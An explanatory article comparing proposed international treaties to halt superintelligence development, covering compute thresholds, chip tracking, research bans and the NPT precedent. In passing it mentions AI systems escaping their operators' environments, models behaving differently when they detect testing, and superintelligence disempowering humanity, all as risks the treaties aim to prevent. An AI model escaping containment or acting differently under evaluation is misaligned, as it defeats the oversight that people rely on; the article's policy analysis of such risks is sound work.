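# Draft international treaties to halt or prohibit the development of superintelligence

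## The texts, their authors and the nuclear treaty behind them

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups outside government have proposed international agreements under which states would stop, cap or conditionally pause the development of superintelligent AI. Some proposals are draft texts, with a preamble and numbered articles that a foreign ministry could edit. Others are blueprints, which describe what a treaty should contain. Nearly all would forbid or license the training of AI models above a certain size, measured by the amount of computation, and would check compliance by tracking the specialised chips that do the computing. Several borrow openly from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. As of December 2026, no government appears to have tabled any of them.

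### Superintelligence, training and compute

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. This wording comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the step before ASI, is AI that performs at human level across the same tasks. This definition of ASI works well enough as a description but is awkward as law, because nobody could apply it with confidence to a system that does not exist yet. The drafts therefore write their own legal definitions.

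Scher and colleagues want a halt because nobody knows how to give a superintelligence goals that match people's. An automated process sets the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, which developers do not write line by line, and Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence built this way would plausibly disempower humanity or wipe it out. Estimates of the danger differ widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI hold that building one with anything like current techniques would lead to extinction. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a one in ten chance of an "extremely bad" outcome once AI outperforms people at everything. A one in ten chance is enough for the case that Scher and colleagues put to governments, since it is far more risk than regulators tolerate from a nuclear plant. Their case is much less persuasive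 to anyone who thinks the true chance is one in a hundred thousand.

The automated process is called training, and it is mostly what the treaties regulate. A modern AI model is a neural network, in effect a very long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs data through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a vast number of times. The first large run on general data is called pre-training. Further training of the same model, for instance to make it better at reasoning or following instructions, is called post-training. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or do work, without changing its weights.

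All this costs arithmetic. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), roughly one addition or multiplication, and a common rule of thumb puts the bill for pre-training at six operations per weight for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is the total number of operations, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is the rate at which hardware performs them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses FLOPS, with a capital S, for the rate, a common notation that is easy to confuse with the total.

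A limit on training is enforceable because the total computation in a training run is tied to the rate at which the chips work. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier MIRI draft, puts the speed of one H100, the Nvidia chip that several of the texts use as a unit of measurement, at about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At full speed, a single H100 would need some 190 years to train the model in the example. Ten thousand would need a week, or two weeks at half speed, which is more realistic. A treaty can therefore set one ceiling, in FLOP, on what anyone may train and another, in H100-equivalents, on the hardware anyone may keep without supervision. If the hardware ceiling is low enough, secretly exceeding the training ceiling would take impractically long.

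*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) gave the argument that most later texts rely on for regulating computing power, or compute: it is a physical resource, easy to detect, and every AI system needs it whatever its design. Better algorithms and data also improve AI, but an algorithm can be sent by email, while ten thousand chips need a building, a power line and a supplier, and there are few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists them: ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a training-compute threshold as an "initial filter", because models trained with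 more compute have tended to be more capable, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws.

A compute threshold is only an imperfect filter. Scaling laws summarise past observations, as Scholefield and colleagues point out, and are not guaranteed to hold. The bigger problem is that algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about a ninth as much in two years and less than half a per cent as much in five, so a fixed threshold would let through steadily more capable systems. These texts usually address this with a procedure for revising the threshold. MIRI's drafts also restrict AI research itself, which is much more contentious but follows fairly directly from the expectation that algorithms will keep improving that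 quickly.

### Four proposals in five documents

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published the first of the main draft texts in November 2023, in a short paper on a global compute cap. The paper contains a "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence", which has thirteen brief articles in the style of a United Nations convention and names the Secretary-General as depositary. The treaty aims to ban all AI systems, civilian and military, trained anywhere in the world with more than an agreed amount of compute, and to regulate systems in a range below that limit. It also provides for emergency plans, a hotline between leaders and protection for whistleblowers. It gives fairly little detail on how it would be carried out. It does not create an agency to verify compliance, but commits the states to negotiate in good faith to create one.

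*A Narrow Path* followed in October 2024 from ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti directs. Scholefield and colleagues list its authors as Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. It is broader than a treaty, since much of it concerns laws that individual countries should pass. The plan has three phases. In the first, national laws and institutions keep anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. In the second, the only one that strictly concerns treaties, international institutions make sure that the ban survives rivalry between states and rogue projects. In the third, once those institutions are in place, scientists work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

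The Conditional AI Safety Treaty comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to inform public debate about existential risks. Its director, Otto Barten, set out the idea in a magazine article, *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, which TIME's *Otto Barten* page dates to 15 November 2024. Signatories, which would have to include the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would judge when that was. A longer paper by Scholefield and colleagues appeared in March 2025. It mostly reviews other people's proposals and ends with the treaty as a list of recommended provisions, with no articles, so this too is a blueprint. The treaty is conditional because the halt depends on the institutes' judgement, whereas the other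 texts stop development above a line whether or not anybody has shown a particular model to be dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues also give a political reason for this choice. They suspect that people may respond only to concrete harm, and they want incident reporting in place so that the evidence accumulates.

MIRI has published two versions of its draft treaty. The book version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, came out in September 2025 as online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It contains the text of a "Treaty on the Prevention of Artificial Superintelligence", with notes on each article's reasoning and historical precedents. In the notes, the drafters say that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and that their numerical thresholds are guesses. The treaty aims to stop anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence.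 A new international agency would oversee it, with a structure borrowed from the body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote the second version, dated November 2025. This is the MIRI agreement, the most complete of all the texts. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language digest from May 2026, the full report runs to more than fifty pages with appendices and contains fifteen articles. The agreement's purpose is to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until it can be developed safely. The most visible change from the September version is that a coalition led by the United States and China replaces the world agency. The agreement also uses "does not develop" where the book version has "shall not develop". Treaty drafters ordinarily keep "shall" for binding duties,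 so the newer text reads a little less like a treaty, although its requirements for states are hardly milder.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), a third publication, is the sixteen-page conference version of the full report of the same title and adds little to the proposal. It was published in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference on 15 July 2026. In the abstract, the authors still concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They offer the text as an end goal, and the full report includes a staged route to it that begins with small transparency measures between Washington and Beijing.

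### Their relatives

Four other proposals come up often in this literature. The MAGIC paper of October 2023, by Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a single multinational laboratory, the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and a moratorium everywhere else. It expressly leaves aside whether states would accept the moratorium and what rules would enforce it. Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), in circulation by early 2025, includes a similar shared laboratory and adds a commission to oversee the agreement. Scholefield and colleagues class TAISC with the proposals written in the style of a multilateral treaty. They reject such a laboratory for their own scheme, which would not exempt an international research institute from the rules.

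The paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues first appeared in June 2025. One of its eight authors, Joep Meindertsma, belongs to PauseAI, an activist group that campaigns for a global pause, and most of the others are independent. The paper is a blueprint for a "Compute Pause Button", which combines limits built into chips, records of where every chip goes, and export and production controls. These would be put in place ahead of time so that governments could stop large training runs when they chose to. The paper does not assume that the political will or the technology is ready. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which later proposals cite in its 2025 version, argues for closing the "gates" to AI that is at once smarter than humans, autonomous and general, and for building powerful tools instead. It is the least treaty-like of the group, but its hardware controls are specific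 enough that Koopmanschap and Barten could compare it with the rest.

These texts agree on a great deal, partly because their authors overlap, so they shouldn't be counted as eight or nine independent verdicts. Miotti contributed to the compute-cap treaty, MAGIC and *A Narrow Path*. Bilge wrote TAISC and co-wrote *A Narrow Path*. Barten is behind the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and, with Raymond Koopmanschap from the Pause Button paper, the 2026 comparison. Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from earlier work at MIRI, and the MIRI agreement cites their paper in turn. When Koopmanschap and Barten tabulated the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including several of those above, they found that most were slight variants of the same approach. Some of this overlap surely arises because there are only so many ways to find a warehouse full of chips. But a good part of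 it comes from borrowing within a small community that shares its premises about the danger, so a flaw in one text is likely to recur in the others.

The texts also have no state backing. The nearest thing to a state proposal came from Singapore, which called in September 2026 for a UN framework convention on AI safety, a treaty of broad commitments with the details left to later protocols. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reported that the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thought it too late to ask for a pause and wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards. Other leaders at the UN that month called for reining in the race to superintelligence. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed these calls but pressed for practical solutions. That autumn's bills to ban superintelligent AI in the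 United States and Britain, described in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), come closest to the treaties in substance, but as domestic legislation they would not bind other countries.

### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, however rich or technically able.

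Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or acquire them. To verify that promise, Article III requires the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and its inspectors check that none of it has gone into weapons. The treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards.

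In return, the states without nuclear weapons get two things. Article IV affirms their right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and calls for the widest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and nuclear disarmament. Article VI sets no deadline, and non-nuclear-weapon states have complained for decades that the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept this commitment. Even so, the treaty has 191 parties, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

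The NPT appeals to people who want to stop superintelligence because it deals with a technology that is dangerous in one use and valuable in another by monitoring a physical ingredient. Inspectors can weigh and seal uranium and plutonium, and they could at least count AI chips. MIRI modelled the preamble and first article of its drafts on the NPT. The drafts also follow the NPT in leaving technical detail for later: they leave it to annexes, while the NPT left each country to settle the details of its inspections with the IAEA.

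The NPT's record is more troubling as a model. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons; North Korea joined, left and built them. Four exceptions in half a century is a respectable result by the standards of arms control, and *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* acknowledges that the NPT probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But the draft treats a single superintelligence, built by one state outside the agreement, as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that premise even one exception would be too many, so both MIRI versions go beyond the NPT's promise not to help others get the weapons and oblige each member to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop outsiders.

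## What the texts forbid: superintelligence, steps towards it, and research

A treaty on superintelligence has to forbid something that nobody has built and that experts might not recognise until it was too late. The NPT does not define a nuclear weapon, but it has hardly needed to, because five states had exploded one by the time diplomats finished the text in 1968. The texts on superintelligence differ in what they ban. MIRI's drafts ban superintelligence itself, the steps towards it and much of the research behind it. *A Narrow Path* bans particular kinds of system and behaviour. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty imposes bans only after a safety institute has found a danger.

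### A ban that has to cover accidents

Article I of the book version, *If Anyone Builds It*, commits each Party not to develop or deploy superintelligence, or seek to, "by any means", and to prevent everybody within its jurisdiction from doing so. Neural networks may not be the only route to superintelligence, and the words "by any means" ensure that a state could not defend a project by pointing out that it used another technique. The article also bars Parties from carrying out or allowing activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it.

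Scher and colleagues kept this wider commitment in the MIRI agreement and explain it by comparison with the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently, but still allows them to develop and test such lasers. That is tolerable because a laser weapon does nothing until somebody fires it. Scher and colleagues believe that a developer could create a superintelligence by accident, and that no one knows where the point of no return lies. If they are right, a treaty that banned only superintelligence itself, or only its use, would apply too late to help.

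Taken literally, "materially advance" would cover a great deal, including a better dataset or a good textbook. The words "as described in this Treaty" narrow it by referring to the later articles on training, chips and research. Article I is therefore mostly a statement of purpose, and a government would have to consult those articles to see whether a particular project was lawful.

### Defining superintelligence by what it could do

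Article II of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty defines superintelligence as an AI so far above human cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The MIRI agreement uses the same definition. It differs slightly from the everyday definition, which covers all cognitive tasks. A system that was brilliant at designing pathogens and evading detection but mediocre at mathematics might meet the legal definition but not the everyday one. A system better than people at everything might fall outside the legal definition if humanity's defences were good enough to stop it.

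Nobody can apply a definition by outcome in time, because the only conclusive proof that an AI could destroy humanity would be that it had done so. Other tests give weaker evidence, and a reassuring result is the least informative, since a model may have abilities that the testers failed to bring out. Scher (2026), the MIRI agreement's lead author, concedes in a follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, that no one can currently put an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Testers also lack methods that remain reliable when models can tell they are being tested. Any such test also requires a trained model, whereas the agreement is supposed to stop the training. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by what the resulting system could do, but they settled for limiting computation because no one can confidently predict a system's capabilities before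 it is trained.

Article II presumes that a project aims to create superintelligence if it breaks the training limits in Article IV without explicit authorisation from the agreement's technical body. An inspector then has to show only that the project used more computation than the limit allows and had no authorisation, and does not need to establish what the model can do or what its developers intended. Some drug laws similarly presume that anyone caught with more than a certain weight is a dealer.

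The rule will catch some developers who are not trying to build superintelligence, such as a company that trains an oversized model for medical scans without asking permission. Article II contains no procedure for rebutting the presumption, though a state could presumably argue its case under the agreement's provisions for settling disputes. Developers are meant to ask first, and the technical body may grant exceptions, even above the prohibition threshold, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its head considers safe.

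The more serious gap is that the presumption does not cover a project that stays below the limits. If a small group found a way to build a dangerous AI with very little computation, the group would violate Article I, but anyone trying to prove it would have to rely on the outcome definition and its impossible test. Two other parts of Article II are meant to help. One is the category of "dangerous AI activities", which covers anything that substantially increases the risk of superintelligence, including early steps, and which the agreement's institutions can extend. The other is a very wide definition of AI, adapted from a whistleblower bill by the American senator Chuck Grassley, that covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action in the world. Scher and colleagues admit that this definition may be too broad and needs refining to exclude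 spellcheckers. They chose breadth because a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards techniques that fell outside the wording. These wide definitions make it possible to restrict low-compute work, but the restrictions themselves come from the articles on research.

### Forbidden behaviour and "found systems"

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* focuses more on stopping what would probably come before superintelligence than on recognising superintelligence itself. It would ban superintelligence outright and sets four conditions for preventing it for twenty years. The first three prohibit AIs that improve other AIs, AIs that can break out of the environment in which their operators run them, and "unbounded" AIs, whose developers cannot show in advance what they will and will not do. The fourth limits how generally intelligent any system may be. ControlAI's later campaign programme,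 *The Direct Institutional Plan*, has a shorter list that includes bans on deliberately developing superintelligence and on precursors such as automated AI research and hacking. Companies would also have to demonstrate, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities.

ControlAI's ban on "deliberate" development does not cover the accident that MIRI's Article I was written to prevent, so ControlAI relies on its bans on precursors to prevent it. These bans are easier to apply than MIRI's definition in one respect, because an AI that breaks out of its test environment has shown that it can. But an AI that has not broken out may be unable to, or may not have tried, which is why ControlAI puts the burden of proof on the developer. Leading models in late 2026 hack competently and do a growing share of AI research, so a ban on these capabilities would apply to products already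 on sale, whereas in 2024 it was mostly a precaution.

The plan's legal term for the software it covers is "found systems", meaning AI systems found by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people. A large language model is a found system because training set its weights, whereas a tax calculator is a written system because a programmer chose each rule. The term identifies fairly exactly what makes modern AI hard to inspect. MIRI's definition of a training run includes the same idea, since it covers any process that optimises an AI's parameters by gradient-based or other search. MIRI's definition of AI is wider and would also include programs written by hand.

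Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) presents its treaty as a moratorium on dangerous AI development. It measures danger by training compute, rather than by an outcome or a list of behaviours. This test is the easiest to administer, but also the most vulnerable to better algorithms, which could make dangerous systems possible with less compute.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty uses a compute threshold less restrictively. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, developers may legally cross the threshold but must then accept audits. Safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings, and could ask for a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated level. If the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, whether from loss of control,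 some other malfunction or malicious use, governments must ensure that development pauses.

Developers of harmless models lose little under this approach, but it depends entirely on tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter a model's score considerably, and they quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot at present certify a system as safe. The provision is also ambiguous. It requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it requires a pause only when they determine that the model does pose such a risk. An institute that is unsure has no clear instruction, and given the state of testing, institutes would often be unsure.

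### Why MIRI would restrict research, and which research

MIRI's drafts go furthest here because they restrict research as well as training. If a treaty limited only computation, algorithms could still improve, and the chip clusters that inspectors must find would shrink each year until ordinary home computers were powerful enough to be dangerous. Governments might then be unable to monitor every dangerous machine, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to try. They therefore see research restrictions partly as a way to avoid surveillance of everyone's computer.

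Sudden improvements are harder to plan for than steady ones, which would at least give warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI could be worse still if it needed few chips, because the rest of the agreement assumes that dangerous AI needs many.

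Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and names four categories. One is better methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities or dramatically cut the computation required. Another is ways of spreading training across many sites or otherwise evading the limits, since these would let a developer avoid monitored buildings. The other two are advances in making AI chips and designs for faster or more efficient ones. New manufacturing methods could end the dominance of the few companies whose output inspectors can watch. More efficient chips use less power for the same work, which makes a data centre easier to hide.

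None of the list's four categories mentions inference, although Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the ban would need to cover advances in inference, meaning better ways of using a model once it is trained. The article's general opening words could perhaps be read to cover these advances, but a later draft should name inference because reasoning at length before answering is now a major source of AI performance.

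Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal, and the agreement encourages it as long as it does not advance general capabilities. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each Party, sorts restricted research into two classes. Controlled Research may continue, but governments must monitor it and let the division review it, while Banned Research must stop. The article leaves the division to set and revise the boundary between the two classes.

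Parties may not conduct, fund, host, supervise, teach or publish Banned Research, or supply tools for it. Scher and colleagues want to prevent a company from splitting a project between countries so that no government is responsible for the whole. Their example is a firm in one country that hires somebody in a second to operate chips in a third.

Article IV adds a list of permitted techniques, the AI Technique Whitelist. Anyone may train a model below the monitoring threshold by any method without asking permission, but developers above it may use only techniques on the list. On-site American and Chinese inspectors must check the training code against the list and approve the run in writing before it starts. This reverses the usual presumption that whatever the law does not forbid is allowed. The whitelist also helps to expose secret research. A hidden laboratory might invent a better algorithm,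 but to use it on a large declared cluster it would have to show inspectors the code, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had broken the research ban. The whitelist does not help against a laboratory that has its own undeclared chips.

### Keeping track of researchers

Article IX sets out how to verify that restricted research has stopped. It requires each Party to set up or designate a domestic agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them what is restricted and punishes violations. The agency must also provide a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries.

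The MIRI agreement also suggests international interviews with people who used to do restricted research or who now work close to it. The United States and China would conduct them, and the researcher's own government could sit in to prevent misconduct. Officials would track where these people work. Auditors from the two countries would work permanently inside selected organisations, such as former AI companies. Article IX of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft gave the interviews and audits to the proposed world agency instead, and provided for monitoring researchers' "employment status and whereabouts". The MIRI agreement, from November, drops "whereabouts". Both versions have a footnote suggesting that states might extend the idea of crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence.

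The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, is a gentler precedent. It kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in paid, peaceful work so they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Scher and colleagues cite it as a model for employment monitoring and for incentives. The incentives may matter more, because the agreement would put many well-paid people out of a job.

Whether any of this is feasible depends on how many people it has to cover, and Scher and colleagues' estimates vary greatly by the group counted.

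| Group | Estimate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | Common belief in the industry; one laboratory head said fewer than 150 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models add up to 2,708, with an allowance for companies that publish none |
| People attending top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Attendance estimates |
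| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of a model-sharing site and students of a popular course |

Interviewing 5,000 people once a year means about twenty interviews each working day, which a modest agency could manage. Interviewing the conference-goers would mean nearly 300 a day. The million hardware employees are too many to interview, and Scher and colleagues suggest watching the chip companies instead, since no small group could build its own chip factory. These figures count only people, not AIs that could help with the research. The agreement's notes on inference date from August 2025, when existing AIs did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, an assumption that now looks doubtful.

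In the June 2026 paper, Scher examines how governments could verify a research ban, but does not settle what the ban should cover. The paper considers three kinds of violator: a competent state with a secret project, an established and mostly law-abiding company, and rogue academics with few resources. It then lists 28 possible measures, including whistleblower rewards, international search warrants, sting operations, and software that inspectors use to monitor employees' work devices. A few, such as having leaders publicly denounce secret projects, would not normally be called verification.

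Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. A covert project currently needs both chips and skilled people, who might reveal it. Once AI systems can do the research, a project will need only chips and will have no researchers who might inform on it. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the best means of finding hidden projects. For organisations that have declared themselves, automated methods look most promising, such as AI tools that scan a company's code for prohibited work and report only what they flag. Scher also thinks highly of inspecting declared training runs for new methods, which is the check the whitelist was designed for. Many of the tools for verifying how chips are used still need substantial research.

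Scher cites a finding by Peter Barnett, a co-author of the MIRI agreement, that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity to develop. The agreement lets anyone keep up to sixteen outside monitored facilities, so much of the research it restricts could be done on hardware it permits. This problem is limited, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at scale. A covert group could generate ideas with little computing capacity but would need far more to learn which of them were any good. Scher remains uncertain how easy verification would be overall, which seems right.

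### Free inquiry

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They argue that it is unavoidable if the aim is to prevent superintelligence, and that it would do negligible harm outside AI, even if the ban had to be fairly broad within the field. As precedent, they cite the American "born secret" doctrine, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anybody thinks of it, including private citizens. The United States also restricted cryptography as a munition until 1996, and the government can forbid an inventor to disclose a patent application.

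These examples show that democracies have controlled research, but they give less reason to think that controls would work on AI research. Nuclear weapon design began inside a secret government programme, whereas machine learning is in textbooks and public code on millions of computers, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge makes a ban harder. American courts have never finally settled whether "born secret" is constitutional. Their best chance came in 1979, when the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case. A closer model may be the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists voluntarily agreed to hold off certain experiments with recombinant DNA because they were unsure that they could contain the results.

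A related worry is that states would keep these monitoring powers after they were no longer needed, or use them for other purposes. A state that interviews scientists, follows their careers and reads their code could do the same to other people. Scher and colleagues accept that some of their 28 measures could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that several would need extremely careful design. They argue that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might control a superintelligence if there were no agreement. This is a strong argument for a reader who expects superintelligence within a few years, but someone who thinks it is fifty years off would be accepting surveillance now for very little benefit. Automating research may ease the problem slightly, since strictly monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring people.

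### Vagueness

Article VIII depends on words such as "significantly", "dramatically" and "general cognitive capabilities", and researchers who misjudged their meaning could go to prison. The exemption for applications is especially uncertain. The transformer first appeared in 2017 as a system for machine translation, a very specific application, and a panel reviewing it that year would quite possibly have exempted it. To avoid that mistake, a panel would have to treat a great deal of applied work with suspicion.

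Under the agreement, researchers can ask the Research Controls division where the boundary lies, much as an American agency already rules on what counts as a nuclear secret. The division can adjust the boundary as it learns. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans beforehand, which would prevent accidental violations and make it harder to plead ignorance, but also notes that nobody can reliably predict where research will lead. Letting the division decide is a reasonable way to handle borderline cases, but it means that what counts as a serious offence would depend on the division's current opinion.

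A treaty could instead define the offence by intention. The forum post *What could a policy banning AGI look like* asks how a government might word an indefinite moratorium on research aimed at creating something more capable in general than humanity. It rules out indirect answers such as chip controls, and it welcomes policies that no government could strictly enforce. Defining the offence by intention would exempt the translation researcher, but it would also miss the accidents that worry MIRI, and any company could avoid the ban by describing its goals more modestly.

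A vague law that is hard to enforce may still achieve most of what its drafters want. Scher informally guesses that criminalisation would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, since most researchers and nearly all investors prefer to stay within the law, but stresses that the figure is speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, improvements in algorithms that now take a year would take between ten years and a century. Because the estimate is based on how researchers and investors would respond, it is of little use for predicting the progress of a state that deliberately breaks the ban. The calculation also fails if a few violators can replace the missing researchers with AI. A vague law is also more likely to stop cautious scientists doing permitted work than determined ones doing prohibited work.

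### "No AIs improving AIs"

*A Narrow Path* met a version of the same objection as soon as it appeared. In an online discussion, one reader argued that the condition against AIs improving other AIs was not worth including. The reader thought it dealt with few dangers that the other three conditions missed, or dealt with them badly, and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. Someone defending the plan replied that the rule applies only to "found systems", meaning those produced by optimisation, so it leaves human-written code alone and affects a very small part of all AI activity. The reader was not persuaded, because nearly every useful AI today, including ChatGPT, is a found system.

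The rule against using one found system to improve another would be a significant restriction for an AI company, because the definition of a found system exempts nearly all the world's software but hardly any of what people now mean by AI. It would be more restrictive today than in 2024. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, including code for training the next models, and the rule would interrupt that work every day.

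The same events weaken the claim that the condition adds little. If AI systems can do the research, a government does not limit it by capping the number of human researchers or interviewing all of them. MIRI's Article VIII covers research by AI systems only indirectly, by holding states responsible for Banned Research whoever or whatever carries it out, and most of the checks in Article IX concern people. ControlAI's condition covers such research explicitly. The condition may well be too unpopular to pass, as the reader feared, but it has grown more in importance since it was written than any other prohibition in these texts.

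## Limits on training compute

Definitions of superintelligence are open to dispute, so most of the drafters also set a limit on training compute, which can be measured. An inspector who knows how many chips a developer used, how fast they are and how long they ran can estimate the FLOP in a training run fairly well. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit like this prevents disputes over vaguer wording. The analogy slightly flatters compute limits, because kilotons measure the explosion itself, whereas FLOP measure an input to a model, whose danger also depends on many other things.

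### The numbers

Five of the proposals set their limits in FLOP. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty leaves the number open.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above (FLOP) | Report, licence or approval needed above (FLOP) | Limits on computing speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty, 2023 | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | None |
| ControlAI's plan, 2024 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Prohibited above 10¹⁹, licensed above 10¹⁷ |
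| Aguirre's essay, 2025 version | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Prohibited above 10²⁰, remote permission above 10¹⁸ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵ | None given | None given |
| MIRI agreement, 2025 | 10²⁴, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²² | No ceiling; monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents (about 1.6 × 10¹⁶) |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2024–25 | None | Safety institutes decide | None |

The figures for ControlAI's plan and for Al Ramiah and colleagues come from Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, and Aguirre's are in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*. Aguirre's 10²⁵ threshold would only require companies operating in the United States to register runs above it with a government agency, though Koopmanschap and Barten class it as a licensing rule.

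Governments have set higher compute thresholds than MIRI's ban. Scholefield and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, and that President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required reports above 10²⁶. MIRI would therefore prohibit some models trained with a tenth of the compute at which the European rule begins to apply. Bilge's TAISC would let only its joint laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would let nobody exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵, a cap between MIRI's limit and the American threshold.

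Two treaties can also set the same numerical limit but count operations differently. Chips can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and using fewer bits makes each operation faster but less precise. The compute-cap treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, so on a literal reading, a training run done entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would not count toward the cap. The MIRI agreement counts either the raw number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic does not lower a developer's count.

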